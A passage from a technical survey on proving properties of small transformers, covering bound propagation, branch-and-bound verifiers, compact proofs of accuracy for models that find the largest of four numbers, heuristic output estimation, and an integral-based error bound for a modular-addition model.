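The lower bound holds because $(q-l_q)(k-l_k)$ is never negative, and the upper bound holds because $(q-l_q)(u_k-k)$ is never negative. In the example, the lower plane is *q* + *k* − 1, which is always 3 because the two *e*'s cancel. The upper plane is 3*q* + *k* − 3 = 5 + 2*e*, which is at most 7, so the range is now 3 to 7.

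Softmax also needs linear bounds on the exponential and on 1/*y* for positive *y*, which *STR-Cert* (2024) writes out in full. Each curve lies above its tangents and, between any two of its points, below the straight line that joins them. Together with the planes for products, these lines give linear bounds for the whole attention step.

Starting from the margin at the output, the verifier substitutes the bounds layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input, *A*·*x* + *c*, that the margin can't fall below. If each coordinate of an input $x_0$ can move by up to *ε*, then

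$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ A\cdot x_0+c-\epsilon\|A\|_1.$$

This is the same calculation as for the certified radius at the final residual, but the disturbance now enters at the input and passes through every layer. Working backwards through attention is slow because each position depends on all the others, so Shi and colleagues computed the attention bounds forwards and the rest backwards. On small models, this took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 180, and the bounds were almost as tight.

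A *zonotope* keeps the connections in another way, by writing each activation as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, as *q* and *k* are in the example. Multiplying by a fixed matrix or adding activations preserves this form exactly. For the product 4 − *e*², the verifier can replace *e*², which lies between 0 and 1, with ½ + ½*f*, where *f* is a new variable. The result, 3.5 − 0.5*f*, has the same range as the product, 3 to 4. But the link between *e* and *f* is lost, so later steps treat them as independent.

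Nonlinear steps keep adding variables, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that verifiers limit the number of variables to stay fast. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) adapted zonotopes to transformers in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. Their tool, DeepT, certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method.

### Why enclosures widen with depth

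Bounding each nonlinear step can add activations that the network never produces, and the bounds on the next step have to cover those too. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. For each model, they disturbed the embedding of one word at a time in ten short test sentences. The table gives average radii, in Euclidean distance, for models trained on Yelp restaurant and business reviews. The true radius can't exceed the distance in the last column, which is measured to the closest vocabulary word that would change the label.

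| Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With interval bounds, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. Linear bounds do far better but still lose most of the radius by the third layer. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes, which suggests that the bounds became looser and the models did not become much more fragile. This isn't certain, since points between words could change the label at a smaller distance.

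Shi and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in these classifiers' layer normalisation, so the models aren't quite standard transformers. They did this because the bounds were tighter without it and accuracy was similar. They did not attempt BERT, a large pretrained language model, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly.

Zonotopes also widen as they pass through more layers. When Zhang and colleagues propagated them layer by layer through a four-layer synthetic transformer with a disturbance of 0.005, they could certify only 12.5% of cases at the third layer and none at the fourth. Their alternative, which approximates all the earlier layers in one step, recovered the lost cases, but it relies on the sampled error estimate, so their deeper certificates are not proofs.

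Part of the widening comes from bounding one operation at a time. Ataei gives the example of a key that can move only in a direction that raises its attention score and lowers its value. Bounding score and value separately pairs the highest score with the highest value, which no input produces. Ataei's method bounds them together. On every head of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than CROWN's linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. That comparison covers single heads with disturbances added after normalisation, so it isn't a certificate for the whole model.

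Attention is much easier to bound when one position's score is far above the others. If it leads every other score by at least *γ* throughout the region, Ataei's result implies that the other *n* − 1 positions together get less than $(n-1)e^{-\gamma}$ of the weight. With four positions and a lead of 10, that is less than 0.00014. In the largest-of-four models, the score for 50 exceeds the score for 31 by about 23 on average, but exceeds the score for 49 by only about 1.2. Inputs with close numbers are therefore harder to handle with this kind of bound.

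### Splitting the region

*Branch-and-bound* can resolve an "unknown" result by splitting the region into parts and bounding each part separately. It sets aside the parts where it proves the property and keeps splitting the others until none are left or time runs out.

Suppose we want to prove that the product of *q* and *k* never exceeds 6. The linear bound of 7 is too weak, so we split the range at *e* = 0. In one half, *q* lies between 2 and 3 and *k* between 1 and 2, and the upper plane is 2*q* + 2*k* − 4, which always equals 4. In the other half, the upper plane is still 5 + 2*e*, but *e* is at most 0, so the bound is 5. Both bounds are below 6, which proves the claim.

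*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of branch and bound. The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero, but curves and products have no such point. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) compute good splitting points in advance and store them in a table, as described in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their tool, GenBaB, then estimates which split will improve the final bound most.

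The GenBaB evaluation used four small vision transformers with one or two layers and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. It excluded images that plain CROWN could certify and images on which an attack succeeded, which left 300 cases across the four models. GenBaB proved 242 within five minutes each, the same software without branching proved 22, and DeepT proved 2. Excluding the easy cases exaggerates the gap, but GenBaB still clearly outperformed DeepT on these models.

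Splitting attention accounted for a minority of the gain. Splitting only the ReLU neurons proved 235 cases, and adding splits at products, exponentials and other operations proved just seven more.

GenBaB also reduces the need to replace softmax before verification. The exact search by Liao and colleagues depended on sparsemax. GenBaB handles softmax directly and works on larger models, though it can time out without an answer.

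### ReLU-catalysed refinement

A tighter plane can sometimes prove a claim without any splitting. The product of *q* and *k* has a second upper plane, which touches the curved surface along its other edges:

$$qk\ \le\ l_k q+u_q k-u_q l_k.$$

In the example this is 5 − 2*e*, which also reaches 7. But the average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, and the average of these two planes is 5 for every *e*, which proves that the product never exceeds 6.

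Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use this idea for every product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate. The tightest upper bound from two planes *A* and *B* is their minimum, which isn't linear. They rewrite it as

$$\min(A,B)=A-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B).$$

For any slope *α* between 0 and 1, *αz* never exceeds ReLU(*z*), so replacing ReLU(*z*) with *αz* gives the safe linear bound (1 − *α*)*A* + *αB*. Setting *α* to 0 recovers the 2020 method. One version of their tool, r-BuFFeT, uses a quick rule to pick 0 or 1 for each product. The other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final margin, and can stop once that bound is positive.

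The experiments covered ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on film reviews (SST) and five on Yelp. Each set had standard transformers with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. Each model had 140 tasks, and each task was to find the largest certifiable radius when the embedding of one word is perturbed, with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. The results are therefore reported as radii rather than as the share of inputs proved.

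With one layer, the new bounds were about as good as those of Shi and colleagues (2020). With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times larger with the quick rule and up to 3.6 times larger with optimisation. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The quick rule did worse than the 2020 method on a few tasks, and the optimised version did worse on one.

Optimisation is slow. The table gives the average time per task on the SST models, in seconds.

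| Model | 2020 method | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

In a smaller test on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and compared the lower bounds on the margin. Their optimised planes improved the bound by only 0.46% on average. Tighter softmax bounds from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. Much of the slack evidently remains even with better planes for products, at least on that model.

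It is also unclear whether BuFFeT is the best tool available, because its main comparison is with the 2020 method, not with DeepT or GenBaB. The standard models in these tests leave the variance out of normalisation, as the 2020 models did.

### What lies inside the region

These certificates all cover a small region around a chosen input, and their usefulness depends on which other inputs the region contains. For images, a change of 1/255 lets each pixel value move one step up or down. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, so the region can contain about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ actual images, too many to run through the model.

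Text is different because a model only receives the embeddings of real tokens. The largest-of-four model has 64 tokens, so almost every point in its 32-dimensional embedding space corresponds to no token. If a certified ball around the embedding of 50 is too small to reach any other token's embedding, the only real input it covers is the original one, which a single run of the model would have checked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words.

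Regions built from real substitutions avoid this problem. Bonaert and colleagues certified sentences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, including some for which running every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer than certification. Like a claim about a finite task, such a certificate covers a finite set of real inputs, but these are all variants of one sentence.

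A claim about the whole largest-of-four task has to cover every sequence. A certificate for 12, 50, 7, 31 doesn't cover 12, 50, 7, 32 unless its region contains that sequence too. Verification would take less work than running every input only if each region held many sequences, such as all those in which 50 is the largest number. A plain box around the embeddings of 0 to 50 would probably be so wide that the verifier would return "unknown".

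## Shorter proofs from knowledge of the weights

Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds over the whole largest-of-four domain with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run every input. They first worked out how their models find the largest number, then used that knowledge to group sequences so that one calculation covers many of them. A proof of an accuracy bound that takes less computation than running every input is a *compact proof*.

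The 151 models in the main experiment have the same design and different random seeds. Training used 384,000 random sequences per model, less than 2.5% of the domain, so most sequences the proofs cover never appeared in training.

### Selecting, copying and the direct path

Softmax is the only nonlinear step in these models. Everything else is matrix multiplication, which a researcher can do in advance to get tables indexed by tokens. If the input is $t_1,t_2,t_3,t_4$, then apart from small effects of position,

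$$\text{logits}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}a_i\,\text{copy}[t_i]+\text{direct}[t_4],\qquad a=\mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\text{score}[t_4,t_i]\big).$$

The *score* table holds the attention score between the last number and each number in the sequence. The *copy* table holds the 64 logits that a number contributes if it gets all the attention. The *direct* table holds what the last number adds to the logits through the residual stream, bypassing the head. Each of these tables is 64 by 64. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position on the scores and on the copying.

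Gross and colleagues analyzed the score table with a *singular value decomposition*, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns ordered from largest to smallest. Each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The first pattern in the score table is about 620 times as large as the second. Its row rises steadily and its column is nearly constant, so scores rise with the size of a number almost regardless of the last number.

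In the copy table, a number's own logit is on average about 21.7 higher than the others in its row. It is the highest in the row for every number above about 6. The exceptions rarely affect the answer, because all four numbers are below 7 in only about one sequence in 7,000. Entries in the direct table average 2.5 in size, too small to change most answers. The model therefore attends to the largest number and copies it to the output.

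### A theorem about any weights

Each proof in the study has two parts. One is a computation *C* that takes a model's weights *θ* and returns a number. The other is a written argument that, for every possible setting of the weights,

$$C(\theta)\ \le\ \text{accuracy of the model with weights }\theta.$$

Running *C* on a particular model then gives a bound for that model. People write the argument once and rerun only the computation for each new model. This let the team apply the same 102 proof strategies to every model.

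Because the argument holds for all weights, misunderstanding how the model works can't make the bound false. If one of the models attended to the smallest number instead of the largest, the inequality would still hold, and *C* would return a value close to zero.

A computation that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality with almost no operations, but its bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but useless. At the other extreme, the brute-force loop returns the exact accuracy but takes the most operations. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of operations in *C*, since the written argument is short by comparison.

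To compute the bound, *C* sets the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out to their most harmful values, whereas an ordinary ablation would use zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. For instance, position doesn't matter in their explanation, so *C* gives the position terms their most harmful values. If the right answer still scores highest, it does so wherever the numbers are in the sequence, and one calculation covers every order.

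### The cubic proof

The longest of the compact proofs examines only *pure sequences*, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other, repeated as needed. In 12, 50, 7, 31, the largest number is 50 and the last is 31, which leaves two free positions. Filling both with 12 or both with 7 gives the pure sequences 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. If the model answers 50 on both, it also answers 50 on the original sequence.

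The reason is a property of weighted averages. Take a wrong answer, such as 49. For each number in the sequence, let *v* be the amount by which its row of the copy table favours 49 over 50, and let *w* be the exponential of its attention score. With position left aside, the head's contribution to 49's lead over 50 is

$$\frac{N+v_a w_a+v_b w_b}{W+w_a+w_b},$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers in the free positions, and *N* and *W* collect the terms from 50 and 31. The pure sequences give

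$$\frac{N+2v_a w_a}{W+2w_a}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{N+2v_b w_b}{W+2w_b}.$$

The mixed sequence's numerator is the average of the pure sequences' numerators, and its denominator is the average of their denominators, so its fraction always lies between theirs. For example, if *N* = −100, *W* = 10, $w_a=1$, $v_a=5$, $w_b=2$ and $v_b=4$, the pure sequences give −7.5 and −6, and the mixed one gives about −6.7. The direct path adds the same amount to all three because they end in the same number. So 49 can't win on the mixed sequence unless it wins on one of the pure ones.

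A simpler argument would bound the weighted average by its largest term, which means putting all the attention on the most harmful number. That leaves no attention on 50, so the bound is 0%. Pure sequences avoid this because each one has attention weights that the model could actually produce.

If 20 different numbers pass the test in a case with two free positions, the argument covers all 20² = 400 ways of filling them. Ignoring order, there are about 179,000 pure sequences to test, compared with 16.8 million sequences in the domain. Each test also takes little computation because *C* looks up most of what it needs in the tables. The total is about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. The proof is called "cubic" because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

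The average bound is 0.9531, and the models' average accuracy is 0.9992. The bound is lower because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever one of its pure sequences fails, and because it takes the worst case over positions. The proof doesn't establish whether the models are right on the remaining 4.7% of sequences, so it gives no protection against someone who picks inputs from among them.

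The strategy carries over to longer sequences. At lengths 5, 10 and 20, the average bounds were 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884, and the computation took under two minutes. At length 20 the strategy takes about 2²⁹ operations, far fewer than brute force takes at length 4. The cases can be reweighted for a different mix of inputs, although Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor if the mix is far from uniform.

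### Cheaper than cubic

A proof whose compute grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size can't check every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues built 100 such *subcubic* strategies by combining a few tricks, most of which split one joint worst case into separate worst cases.

Any number far below the largest gets little attention, so the proof can avoid testing such numbers one by one. It fixes a gap *g* and assumes that every number at least *g* below the largest has the most harmful copying behaviour found among them. If a sequence contains a smaller number that is less than *g* below the largest, the proof counts the sequence as wrong without checking it. A wider gap rules out more sequences this way. If *g* were 5 in every case, the proof would lose about 23% of the domain.

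Another trick separates the direct path from the copying. The direct path's effect depends on the last number, and most of the copying depends on the largest. The proof finds the worst direct effect over all last numbers and adds it to the copying effect of each possible largest number, instead of adding the two effects for every pair of last and largest numbers.

Adding the separate worst cases of two quantities can give a bound that is far too pessimistic when both depend on the same variable. For example, a proof might need the minimum of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where each variable has two possible values. The minimum of *f* and the minimum of *g* may require different values of *y*, so adding them can give a number lower than any value the sum can take.

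| | *y* = 1 | *y* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *f* for the two values of *x* | 0, 1 | 10, 11 |
| *g* for the two values of *z* | 10, 12 | 0, 4 |
| Mean of *g* over *z* | 11 | 2 |

The true minimum is 10, for either value of *y*. Minimising *f* and *g* separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses *y* = 1 for *f* and *y* = 2 for *g*. The *mean-plus-difference trick* moves the mean of *g* into the first term:

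$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g]\ \ge\ \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)]+\min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)].$$

The first minimum is now the smaller of 0 + 11 and 10 + 2, which is 11. The second is −2, from the column for *y* = 2. The bound is 9, which is almost exact, and the calculation still handles only two variables at a time. The trick works well where *g* varies a lot with *y* and little with *z*, and a researcher has to understand the model to know where that is.

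A further saving comes from replacing a whole table with its largest pattern and bounding what is left over. A bound taken from the singular values alone turned out to be weak. Softmax and the choice of the highest logit depend only on differences within a row, so it is enough to bound those. If a table is the product of matrices *A* and *B*, the difference between any two entries in row *i* is at most

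$$\sum_l |A_{il}|\,\max_{j,k}\,(B_{lj}-B_{lk}),$$

which takes less work than multiplying *A* by *B*.

The table gives averages over the 151 models, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of 2.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
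| Subcubic, no mean-plus-difference | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified score table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Same, singular values only | 2²² | 0.284 | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct table | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Same, singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | 2¹³ |

The last bound guarantees right answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Simplifying the score or direct table did not meaningfully reduce the computation at this size, because every strategy still has to multiply out the copy table. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound that table with little computation, and they attribute this partly to not understanding how the weights let the models copy as well as they do. Copying 64 numbers perfectly would take 64 independent directions, but the residual stream has only 32.

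### How much a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its *unexplained dimensionality*, the count of free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the model consists of three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, joined in a known way. These tables hold 12,800 numbers, or 2¹⁴ when the exponent is rounded to the nearest integer.

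Shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues call a suggestive correlation. Part of the correlation is probably automatic, since a computation with fewer free numbers tends to take fewer operations. The number of unexplained dimensions is also a poor indicator of a bound's quality. Subcubic proofs with nearly the same number give bounds ranging from 0.70 to almost zero, because the number depends on how much structure a proof assumes, regardless of how well that structure fits the model.

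The tightness of the bound is a better guide to how well an explanation fits the model. Some subcubic proofs treat the score table as a single pattern, which is more accurate for some models than for others. Gross and colleagues measured this accuracy by the ratio of the table's first singular value to its second. For the proofs that rely on singular values alone, models with a higher ratio had tighter bounds, and a straight line accounts for 41% of the variation. In the versions with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, it accounts for 22% to 42%. So a more faithful explanation seems to give a tighter bound at the same proof length, though other factors clearly matter too.

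When all the strategies are pooled, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are also shorter, and shorter proofs simplify the model more and lose more detail.

The team learned little new about the models from the proofs. They did find that replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the direct path barely depends on the last number.

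### Small errors in the worst case

The score table is the product of four matrices: the embedding, *Q*, the transpose of *K*, and the embedding again. A proof could in principle save work by simplifying each matrix separately and never multiplying them out. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the actual combined error was small, but the bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

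Each entry of the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, one for each route through the three inner dimensions. Suppose the error in every term has size *δ* and a random sign. Most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about √32,768 ≈ 181 times *δ*. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the total error is 32,768 times *δ*. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can show that the signs don't all agree. The team knew no way to show this without multiplying the matrices, which they were trying to avoid.

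Each additional layer adds more multiplications, which widen the gap between the typical error and the worst-case error. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to make compact proofs work for large models, because no further discovery about the network would shorten the proof.

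### Estimates that assume errors do not conspire

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their study, mainly researches such estimates. To estimate the score table's error, one would assume that the 32,768 terms mostly cancel, and revise the estimate only if someone pointed out a reason why they don't.

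In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a standard for these methods, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that for every type of network, some estimator is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The estimator's error must be no larger than this on average over a range of questions about the network, given an explanation roughly no longer than the weights.

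The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the Center has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the network then returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would use the results to correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs.

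In return, the approach could estimate events too rare to sample. The post's example is a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Seeing the failure would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results. The Center expects the explanation that makes this possible to be about as large and as hard for people to follow as the network itself, so this approach gives up the human understanding that the compact proofs rely on.

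In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes the aim as breaking a network into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you". In an example from number theory, one can estimate how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors by assuming that each number has a 50% chance of this and that different numbers are uncorrelated. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption in the limit, but not the second. The researcher accepts that an estimate built on such assumptions could be badly wrong, but argues that every failure must have a structural cause, which someone could then give to the estimator as advice. This is a conjecture, and the researcher says the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

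The strongest results so far concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. They start with the distribution of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, the mean of each neuron's output, how the outputs vary together, and higher-order statistics called *cumulants*, which describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and usually gives a better estimate.

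On random ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same compute. With four hidden layers, they had between a hundredth and a tenth. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage is clearest for rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many random runs would usually include no such event.

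None of this applies yet to the largest-of-four models, which have trained weights and use attention. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random weights, and they list trained networks as a key open challenge. When they used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for networks with random weights.

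The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. According to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding even these networks. The largest-of-four models are larger, with 8,320 parameters, so the difficulty of understanding a network evidently depends on what it has learned as well as on its size.

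Even a successful estimate would give a different kind of guarantee from a compact proof. The theorems of Wu and colleagues bound the average error over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network can be further off. A compact proof can't overstate a model's accuracy, apart from rounding error.

### Proof length as a measure of explanation

Gross and colleagues also propose using proofs to grade explanations, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof and a tighter bound. This would help when two research groups explain the same network in incompatible ways. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions one such case, the permutation networks from *A Toy Model of Universality*, for which a later paper proposed a mechanism inconsistent with the original.

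Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify separate observations. They conclude that compact proofs are a promising approach because they take many of these criteria into account. Their judgement is not fully independent, because Jaburi wrote the text of one of the proofs in the study of models that find the largest of four numbers.

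Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate three meanings of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Gross and colleagues instead measure proof length by the number of steps a computation takes to run. A loop that tests every input explains nothing about how the model works. Counting steps correctly ranks it as the least simple proof, whereas program length would rank it among the simplest because it is only a few lines long.

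But the number of operations on one small model is also a crude measure. The proofs with a simplified score table use more understanding than the plain subcubic proof but require slightly more operations. Length also has to be judged together with the bound, since the shortest proof is the one that always returns 0. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, suggests a different standard based on the matching sampling principle, under which an explanation is good if it lets an algorithm predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Explanations that are useful for prediction but can't support a proof would also count as good under that standard.

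## Extending short proofs to layers of nonlinear neurons

The short proofs for the largest-of-four models depend on multiplying matrices into tables in advance. A layer of nonlinear neurons, which those models lack, would prevent multiplying together the matrices on either side of it. Yip and colleagues note that *k* square matrices of width *m* reduce to a single matrix with *m*² numbers, but with a ReLU between each pair, all *km*² numbers still matter.

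Consecutive linear steps can be merged into one. For example, doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying by six. But no single linear formula can replace ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1) + ReLU(*x* − 2), because its slope is 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on *x*. Each neuron with its own threshold adds another linear piece. In a layer of 512 neurons, different inputs activate different subsets, and tabulating the layer's outputs means computing a row for every input, which is brute force again.

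In late 2024, researchers avoided this problem for two tasks by finding a pattern across the neurons. For addition modulo 59, the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a known value. For composing permutations, a symmetry lets one input represent all 14,400.

### Addition on a circle

Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that read two numbers *a* and *b* and an equals sign. The four attention heads always give each number a weight of ½, so attention only averages, and the 512 neurons perform all the nonlinear computation. Training used 80% of the 3,481 pairs, and the models answer all 3,481 correctly.

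Such a model places the 59 numbers around a circle. At *frequency* 12, the number *a* sits at 12*a*/59 of a turn, so 5 sits at 60/59 of a turn, just past 0. Angles wrap around as sums modulo 59 do, so adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. The model that the team studied most closely uses the four frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Below, *k* stands for a frequency multiplied by 2π/59, so the angle of *a* is *ka*.

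Averaging the points for *a* and *b* gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos ka+\cos kb\\ \sin ka+\sin kb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the summed angle, and the neurons have to double that angle to get *k*(*a* + *b*). If the factor in front is negative, the midpoint points the opposite way, but doubling turns this half-turn into a full turn, so the result is the same. Earlier work had named this method the "pizza" algorithm but had confirmed the doubling only by running every input, and how the neurons did it was unknown.

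Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works at one frequency. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. Two angles describe each neuron. Its input phase *φ* sets the direction it responds to most strongly, and its output phase sets which answers it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. At frequency 12, a straight line fits this relation with an *R*² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), and the input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, about 3 degrees apart on average.

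### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Apart from the factor $|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}|$, which is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, a neuron with input phase *φ* changes the logit of answer *c* by a weight times

$$h(\phi)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi).$$

Think of each neuron as a rectangle whose height is *h*(*φ*) and whose width is the weight. With the phases spread around the circle, the rectangles roughly fill the area under *h*, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

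$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}h(\phi)\,d\phi=\frac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 59, so the right answer gets the highest score.

The two thirds is easy to check. Substitute *θ* = *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*, which turns the second cosine into cos(2*θ* − *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Expanding it gives one term with cos 2*θ* and one with sin 2*θ*. The sine term integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos *θ*) is the same on both sides of zero and sin 2*θ* changes sign. What remains is cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) times

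$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\frac12\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)\,d\theta=\frac12\left(2-\frac23\right)=\frac23.$$

The limits shrink to ±π/2 because the ReLU is zero outside that range. The doubled output phase makes this work because it puts the 2*θ* into the integral.

A decent approximation requires few neurons. When *a* + *b* and *c* are both 0, the exact value is 0.667; twelve evenly spaced rectangles of equal width give 0.715, and twenty-four give 0.678.

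### Bounding the error without running inputs

To turn this reading into a guarantee, Yip and colleagues bound the gap between the rectangles and the integral. They split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and bound the second half, since the first integrates to zero and is linear anyway. The slope of the curve they integrate is never steeper than 2, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are. At a distance *d* from the neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2*d*. For a rectangle of width *w* centred on its phase, the error is at most

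$$\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}2|x|\,dx=\frac{w^2}{2}.$$

In a trained model the rectangles are somewhat off centre, which makes the bound larger, and the bound has a further term for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly double the input phase. Once the phases and widths are known, calculating the bound takes one step per neuron. The calculation doesn't depend on the two inputs or the candidate answer, so it covers all 205,379 combinations of them.

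The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral. A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous, since guessing that the integral is zero would do as well.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. The rectangles overshoot the curve where they are dense and undershoot it where they are sparse, and much of this error cancels. The team knows of no way to account for the cancellation with little computation. Gross and colleagues met the same obstacle when they simplified matrices separately.

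The pattern also appears in other models. Of 151 models trained from different seeds, 100 have matching input and output frequencies in every neuron with a clear frequency. These 100 models use 358 frequencies in total. For 82% of those frequencies, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound in that group was slightly under half the vacuous level. Of the other 51 models, 27 have only a few mismatched neurons.

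### What the integral leaves out

None of this proves that a model adds correctly. Yip and colleagues have not yet bounded the full logits or the accuracy, and their appendix lists the terms that such a bound would still have to include, among them the neurons' bias and the path that bypasses the MLP. Running the model on all 3,481 inputs establishes its accuracy with very little compute. The bound they do have is evidence about how the layer works, and that a layer of neurons can be compressed at all.

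The account was also incomplete in a way that the error bound didn't show. If the integral fully explained the logits, they would be proportional to $|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}|\cos(k(a+b-c))$. That formula fits the model's logits with an *R*² of 0.86. Removing the first factor raises the *R*² to 0.98, but the resulting formula comes from a different method, the "clock" algorithm, in which the neurons multiply their inputs together.

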